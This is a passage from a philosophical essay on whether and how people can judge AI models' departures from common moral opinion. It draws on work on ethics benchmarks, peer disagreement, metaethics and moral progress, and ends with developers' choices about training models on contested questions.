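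Agreement between models with very different training would be better evidence. If TypewriterLM, trained on old English text, and Lüshi-1840, trained on old Chinese text, both condemned something rarely condemned in either model's training text, a shared website couldn't be the reason. But such models reason poorly and aren't free of later influence. People aren't fully independent raters either, because they grow up with the same customs. 1,000 people who learned to like bacon as children provide much less evidence about whether eating pigs is wrong than 1,000 separate investigations would.

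### The case against any ethical benchmark

In *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical a model is. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A benchmark is a set of test items plus a way of scoring answers, so it needs correct answers.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore assumes that there are moral facts and that researchers can find out what they are. Philosophers dispute both, so researchers can't take either for granted.
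3. What researchers actually have is data about opinions. The Moral Machine's data record which victims people say a self-driving car should spare, and it doesn't follow that the car should spare them.
4. Moral dilemmas make especially poor test items because philosophers design them to have no right answer.
5. Even if there are moral facts, the real world contains endless unusual situations, and no set of test items can cover them all.

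On the fourth point, they note that Philippa Foot invented the trolley problem to think about abortion. People have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys, which makes it easier to see which principles they rely on. A researcher who scores a model's answer to the trolley problem as correct treats a tool for examining disputes like the one over model B as a question with a known answer.

They also worry about how companies would use the scores. A carmaker whose system matched the survey data could advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's, even though the match would show only that the system agreed with the people surveyed.

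LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that developers might be able to train a system on morality and check its answers even if there are no moral facts. Unicorns don't exist, but developers can still do this for a system that tells pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the pictures are real and that people agree about what counts as a unicorn. A benchmark built on moral conventions would measure conventions, which differ between groups, and calling the result "ethics" would be misleading. They recommend talking about values instead, because researchers would then have to say which values they mean and whose.

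The advice is good, but the claim of impossibility seems too strong. A benchmark needs some answers to be right and others wrong, which is a weaker assumption than moral realism in the usual sense. McGrath makes this point about followers of Kant who think moral truths come from a procedure of reasoning, such as asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. People can carry out the procedure badly, so some will be better at it than others. An examiner who accepted the procedure could score a model on how well it reasoned that way, without believing in moral facts that exist independently of everyone's reasoning.

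The fifth step would also rule out too much. No driving test covers every road and no medical exam covers every patient, but people who pass are still more likely to do well than people who fail. LaCroix and Luccioni say that rare situations matter more in ethics because mistakes can do serious harm. That is a reason to be cautious about a high score, as it would be with a surgeon's exam score, but it doesn't make the score meaningless.

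The objection to survey data still applies to anyone who uses the data alone. An examiner could instead state her moral premise, for example that it is wrong to beat a dog for fun, and report how often a model's answers fit it. Nearly everyone would accept that premise, and anyone who didn't would know to ignore the score. She could do the same with disputed premises, scoring the model once by the values of most Americans and once by the values of people who oppose speciesism. Both scores could be accurate, but readers would still have to decide which values to care about.

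## Whether relying on one's own moral views is a fault

A reader choosing whether to score a model by most Americans' values or by the values of people who oppose speciesism will probably consult their own moral views. A meat-eater will then prefer the first score, on which model A does badly. This looks circular, and philosophers who study disagreement have worked out in some detail when it is, mostly using examples in which people calculate different shares of a restaurant bill.

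### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Two friends each work out their share of a bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. In past disagreements, they have been right equally often. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, notes that philosophers on nearly all sides think the first friend should become much less confident in $43. But she could also reason that since the answer is $43 and her friend got $45, her friend must have made a mistake this time.

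Christensen's independence principle applies when people judge how far to trust someone else's belief in order to decide whether to change their own. It forbids them to rely on the reasoning behind their own initial belief. Without some rule of this kind, an untrained person could dismiss any number of experts, one after another, on the ground that he is right and they disagree with him.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates the problem with such dismissals by imagining two friends who judge a long series of horse races without being told the results. They start out trusting each other equally, but whenever they disagree, one of them thinks he is 70 per cent likely to be right. After 100 disagreements, he will credit himself with about 70 correct answers and his friend with 30, and conclude that he is the better judge, even though he has learned nothing about how any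 of the races turned out. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Elga compares it to checking one's colour vision by looking at many walls and noting each time that the wall is the colour it seems to be.

A user can do the same to a model. Suppose a meat-eater at first trusts model A's moral judgment as much as his own, then disagrees with it 100 times and decides A was wrong in 70 of those cases. He now has an apparent track record for A, but it consists entirely of his own opinions.

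In the calculation with q, r and b, the independence principle roughly means setting q, the probability that the departing view is correct, to 0.5 while judging the model. If b is the same for both models, A and B then get the same rating, and nobody can say that one reasoned and the other parroted just because of what they concluded.

Thomas Kelly objects that a rule like this throws away evidence. In his example, as Christensen retells it, two equally capable people look at evidence that supports 20 per cent confidence in some claim. One reads it correctly and arrives at 20 per cent, while the other misreads it and arrives at 80. If they split the difference, both end up at 50, regardless of who read the evidence correctly. Christensen replies that they aren't equally rational at 50. The second person still has the original evidence as a reason to go lower. The first read the evidence well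 and then received misleading evidence that she had misread it, and respecting misleading evidence is no fault. This is a good reply, but it implies that someone who opposed slavery for excellent reasons in 1750 might have had to doubt her view because people she had every reason to respect disagreed with her.

The principle does let people keep their view in some cases. Suppose the first friend works out the bill on paper, checks it repeatedly with a calculator and gets $43 every time, while the second claims to have done the same and got $45. Two careful people almost never disagree after checks like these, so one of them is probably joking, drunk or lying. The first friend can rule that out for herself much better than for the second. She could have reasoned this way before she saw the bill, so her reasoning doesn't rely on her answer.

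A long run of disagreements can also restore a person's confidence. Christensen imagines that 99 per cent of almanacs are right 98 per cent of the time, and the rest are junk, right 1 per cent of the time. A woman has excellent reason to think hers is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts hers on a single yes-or-no question, her confidence in her almanac's answer should fall from 98 per cent to about 60 per cent. If it contradicts hers on 17 questions in a row, she should conclude that the stranger's almanac is junk and trust her own again.

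So if a model contradicts a user on every moral question, he may suspect that the model is broken without assuming that any particular verdict is wrong. But he must already trust his own moral judgment more than the model's. It's not obvious what he could cite to support that trust, whereas the woman could cite her almanac's reliable publisher.

### No standpoint outside morality

The best case for relying on one's own moral views is that nobody can judge moral questions without relying on some moral views. Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, criticises "archimedean" philosophers, who claim to assess morality as a whole from outside it.

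Dworkin imagines an argument about abortion in a case where doctors have diagnosed a serious fetal abnormality. One person says abortion is forbidden and another says it is mandatory. A third says it is permissible but not required, which puts him between the first two but still commits him to saying both are wrong. A fourth says all three are mistaken because moral judgments can't be true or false. Dworkin argues that the fourth person isn't neutral either, because the fourth view also implies that people are mistaken to oppose or demand an abortion on moral grounds.

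Other sceptics more openly rely on one moral view to reject many moral claims. People who say morality is empty because there is no God assume that only a divine will could give it authority. Those who say morality is relative to culture often believe that universal moral claims show too little respect for other cultures.

An observer who declines to judge model A, saying that questions about meat have no right answer, may be taking a side. He can stay out of the dispute if he means only that he doesn't know the answer, but if he means that there is none, he is telling vegetarians that their objection to pig farming is mistaken.

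People are in much the same position with their senses, as Vavova pointed out in her reply to debunkers, and nobody thinks it a fault to believe a wall is red because it looks red. The comparison is limited, since people agree about the colours of walls far more than they agree about abortion, but it helps show how Dworkin and Elga can both be right. A person may use her eyes to find out the colour of a wall, but she can't use her answer to prove that her eyes are better than her neighbour's. Similarly, a meat-eater may use his moral judgment to decide whether farming pigs is wrong, but he can't treat A's disagreement with him about pigs as proof that A is a poor judge.

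Dworkin's argument also doesn't show that people may rely on any moral view they like. Even if there is no standpoint outside morality, there may be one outside a particular dispute. People might be able to set aside their views on the disputed question and still rely on their other moral views, as a judge can withdraw from her brother's trial and still hear other cases.

### Ann, Beth and the questions around abortion

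It can be hard to find a standpoint outside a dispute when the disputed question is tied to many others. Elga's example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who stand at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are important in the correct ethical theory. Ann thinks that Beth is wrong about most of these too. Elga argues that Ann need not give Beth's view of abortion the same weight as her own:

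1. Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself. She still has her views on the linked questions, and judged by those, Beth has a poor record.
2. Beth can object that those views are also in dispute. Suppose Ann sets aside the whole cluster.
3. Ann now has very little left to judge Beth by. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but her opinion about which abilities make someone good at ethics is bound up with the views she has just set aside.
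4. Ann therefore has no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is on these questions, and in particular no opinion that Beth is her equal.
5. Since people have to give equal weight only to those they regard as equals, Ann may keep her view.

By contrast, if Ann and Beth disagree about 5,243,324 × 922, Ann can judge Beth by her training and her record with other calculations, without using her own answer.

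Christensen doubts that so little remains in step 4. Ann still knows that Beth is human, intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, and this might support a rough estimate of her reliability. He suggests that Ann's reasons for trusting Beth weaken as their disagreement widens, instead of disappearing at some point. This seems more realistic, since most people who disagree about abortion still agree about theft, broken promises and cruelty to children.

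The main objection is that not knowing who is more reliable doesn't justify confidence, so if Ann can't tell, perhaps she should suspend judgment. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Nathan King. The dispute is between two rules. The stricter rule requires people to move towards a critic's view unless they have independent reason to think themselves more reliable. The more lenient rule requires them to move only if they have independent reason to think the critic is at least as reliable as they are.

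Christensen and Vavova both choose the lenient rule because the strict one leads to scepticism about everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says he saw Elvis's image in his waffle, and that Elvis told him only people in foil hats can think straight. The man disputes nearly everything anyone could use to show he is unreliable. Under the strict rule, his listener would have to doubt most of what she believes.

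This is a strong reason to reject the strict rule, but the lenient rule also has an awkward result. Under it, the more two people disagree, the less either has to learn from the other. Ann could make herself almost immune to Beth's criticism by disagreeing with her about a few dozen more things. Elga denies that he is telling people to listen only to those who already agree with them. He says that people should still consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires most people to defer to others more than they now do.

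### Keeping a view and calling a model biased

A supporter of abortion rights who hears model B's verdict is in a position like Ann's. She knows less about B than Ann knows about Beth. B's scores in mathematics and law are no more help than Beth's film criticism, because she and B's defenders may disagree about whether such skills carry over to ethics. Under the lenient rule, she can keep her view.

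It doesn't follow that she may call B biased. Vavova points out that a person who lacks grounds to treat someone as an equal can't conclude that she is better placed. She can only say that she can't compare herself with the other person. Vavova suggests looking at the dispute as a third party would. Someone who knew only that two people had radically different views of the world would have no idea whether they were equally reliable about anything.

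So the supporter of abortion rights can say that B is mistaken, which is a claim about embryos. Calling B biased, meaning that something in its training distorted its judgment, is a further claim about B, and it needs evidence other than B's verdict on abortion.

The independence principle also affects which model a person should listen to more. Vavova argues that disagreement from human critics should trouble people most when the critic shares their other views. A meat-eater who agrees with model A about bullfighting, cruelty to dogs and experiments on apes should therefore take its answer on farming seriously. Two observers who follow the same principle can take different models seriously, because each observer may agree with a different model on other questions.

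*Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* argues that people can count others' agreement as support for their moral beliefs only if they also treat disagreement as a threat to those beliefs. A user who feels more confident that cruelty to dogs is wrong because A thinks so can't dismiss A's verdict on pigs as a quirk of its training. If he thinks A merely repeats its training text or flatters its users, he should ignore its view on dogs too.

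### Holding moral views provisionally

People can rely on their own moral views carefully or carelessly. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, accept that people have to judge moral change by their own moral views, but want them to treat those views as provisional. Earlier generations made serious moral errors, and there is little reason to think the causes of those errors have gone away. Buchanan and Powell argue that judgments about progress are more reliable if people have good factual information, know how moral norms have been revised before, hear from those who disagree, and guard against predictable biases.

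One such bias comes from inequality. They retell a story from Alexis de Tocqueville about a French aristocrat who wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She comes across at first as a kind and thoughtful grandmother, but then mentions that the leader of a local tax protest had been tortured to death and thirteen others hanged, and approves of the punishment as a fine example. Tocqueville thought people could no longer be so callous once such extreme inequality had ended.

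Inequality can also produce misleading evidence. Where women could get almost no schooling, they had little chance to show their abilities, so everyday experience seemed to confirm that they were less capable than men. Something similar could be true of pigs, since a sow in a narrow crate has little chance to show intelligence. A supporter of model A can use this argument against the public's view of meat, but a defender of model B can't make a similar one, because early embryos have no hidden abilities. That defender may not think abilities matter, though.

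Buchanan and Powell's conditions aren't free of moral assumptions. They include meeting other people on equal terms, which the aristocrat would have considered absurd. Buchanan and Powell also accept that a society may have to overcome some injustice before its members can understand what progress is. This reasoning is circular, but perhaps harmlessly so. People also need working instruments to build better ones, and, as Sauer argued, they judge old mathematics by present standards. The danger is that a society can leave an initial mistake uncorrected while it improves everything else.

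### Progress without independent moral facts

Relying on one's own moral views seems even harder to avoid for an anti-realist, who thinks there are no independent moral facts to appeal to. Anti-realists disagree about how much a critic of a model should be allowed to say.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn holds that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval of cruelty, but that people can still call them true or false. On this account, someone who calls a change progress is endorsing it by his own moral standards. He can still admit that he may be wrong. A meat-eater, for example, can recognise that he would be a better judge if he were better informed or less callous, and that his view of pigs might then change. He can also say that A is mistaken, and would still be mistaken if everyone came to agree with it. These are all moral claims made from within his own outlook, and he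 can't offer a vegetarian any proof that doesn't start from some attitude she might lack.

Richard Rorty concedes more, since he thinks people can hold moral convictions firmly while accepting that nothing outside their own practices supports those convictions. He calls this state of mind irony. For him, progress means coming to regard more kinds of people as "one of us", and he accepts that this is progress as liberal societies see it. Someone who follows him can praise A for extending sympathy to pigs, but can't say that meat-eaters have overlooked a truth. She would instead try to win them over with stories about pigs. Animal advocates already do this, and opponents of abortion do the same with pictures of embryos.

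Dworkin thinks that Rorty's position fails. Rorty says that mountains existed before people, but that this doesn't settle whether they are part of "Reality as It Is In Itself". Dworkin replies that if being part of that reality means that mountains would exist without people, Rorty has already accepted it, and if it means something stranger, nobody was asserting it. Similarly, someone who says that farming pigs is wrong but not *really* wrong has either taken back her claim or added nothing to it.

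The relativist J. David Velleman tries to find a standard that people with different moral views share. Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, reconstructs his argument. People need to interact, and to do so they must make sense of one another. Each community therefore settles on its own ordinary ways of thinking, feeling and acting, which determine what counts as a reason there. Velleman compares reasons to weight. Which way is down depends on where you are, but the same force acts everywhere. The need to understand one another is also the same everywhere, so a way of life can be more or less advanced in how well it meets that need.

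By this standard, a critic can tell people in another society that one of their customs makes it harder for them to understand one another, which they too want to do. Sodoma builds on this idea and treats closing "hermeneutical gaps" as a clear case of moral progress. People face such a gap when they lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience, as many women did before there was a term for sexual harassment.

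The standard helps much less in judging A and B. People who adore dogs and eat pigs may find it hard to explain the difference to their children, so a society that accepted A's verdict might make more sense to its members. But it might make just as much sense to them if they started eating dogs. Neither hens nor embryos take part in the kind of mutual understanding Velleman has in mind. His standard also isn't relative. Sodoma notes that he bases it on a theory of practical reason that is supposed to hold for every community, and someone who thinks morality exists to protect the weak could reject it.

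### Belief, public claims and training

Whether a person may keep a moral belief differs from what she may do with it. *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence* distinguishes two questions that philosophers have recently tried to combine. The first, asked by epistemologists, is whether disagreement weakens the justification for a person's beliefs. The second, asked by the political philosopher John Rawls, is how citizens who reasonably disagree can justify political principles to one another. The article argues that people who follow Rawls have good reason to take no position on the first question.

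A researcher might be entitled to believe that raising pigs for meat is wrong, even after hearing the other side. But if she publishes a paper saying that model A has made moral progress, her readers will mostly be people who eat meat, and she should state her premise to them. She could write that A's verdict is an improvement if species alone doesn't justify worse treatment. That condition is easy to add, and it lets a meat-eater see exactly what he disagrees with.

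Training a model is more serious, because a developer's choices affect people who never agreed to them and may never hear the reasons for them. Suppose the researcher works for a large developer and trains its model to condemn eating meat whenever the subject comes up. She may be right about pigs, but an equally sincere colleague could train the next model to condemn abortion. If sincere conviction were enough to justify training a model this way, both choices would be justified.

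Another reason for restraint is practical. Björkholm (2025), in *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, argues that widespread deep moral disagreements can obstruct moral progress because the people involved stop having a rational conversation. A model that kept condemning what its users eat could make this worse, but one that patiently explained each side might help. This is therefore a reason to be careful about how a model argues, but not necessarily a reason for it to say nothing.

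### Deferring to common norms

A developer that doesn't want to impose its own views could train a model to follow norms that nearly everyone shares and to present several views where people are divided. Anthropic's stated aim for political topics roughly matches the second part of this approach.

Such a rule would treat A's and B's verdicts according to how many people share them, regardless of how good the arguments are. In the United States, nearly everyone accepts eating meat, so the model would probably treat it as acceptable and leave out A's verdict. Opinion on abortion is almost evenly split there, so the model would present B's verdict as one of two respectable views. In a country where nearly everyone opposed abortion, it would endorse B's verdict.

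The rule penalises liberal and conservative departures equally, but it isn't direction-neutral, because it always favours a large enough majority. A developer who uses it to test whether a departure is an improvement has assumed that present opinion is right.

A better defence of the rule is that nobody can yet tell a model's good departures from its bad ones. Suppose a model departs from common norms on 100 questions, and is right on 10 and wrong on 90 because of faults in its training. If the developer can't tell which are which, the model makes 90 mistakes if it always acts on its own view and 10 if it always defers to the majority. Deferring then makes sense even though the majority is sometimes wrong. But the figure of 10 is a guess about how reliable the model is on moral questions. The mistakes may also differ greatly in importance, and one of the 10 could be as serious as slavery.

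The developer can lessen this drawback by applying the rule only to what a model does, not to what it argues. Model A could give a user a good recipe for roast pork and still answer honestly if he asks what it thinks of pig farming. He would hear a case against the majority's view and could reject it. The line between arguing and acting isn't sharp, though, because a model that talks to millions of people can change common norms just by answering their questions. If it only repeats those norms, it may entrench them, and the developer will then be deferring partly to opinions that its own model helped to produce.
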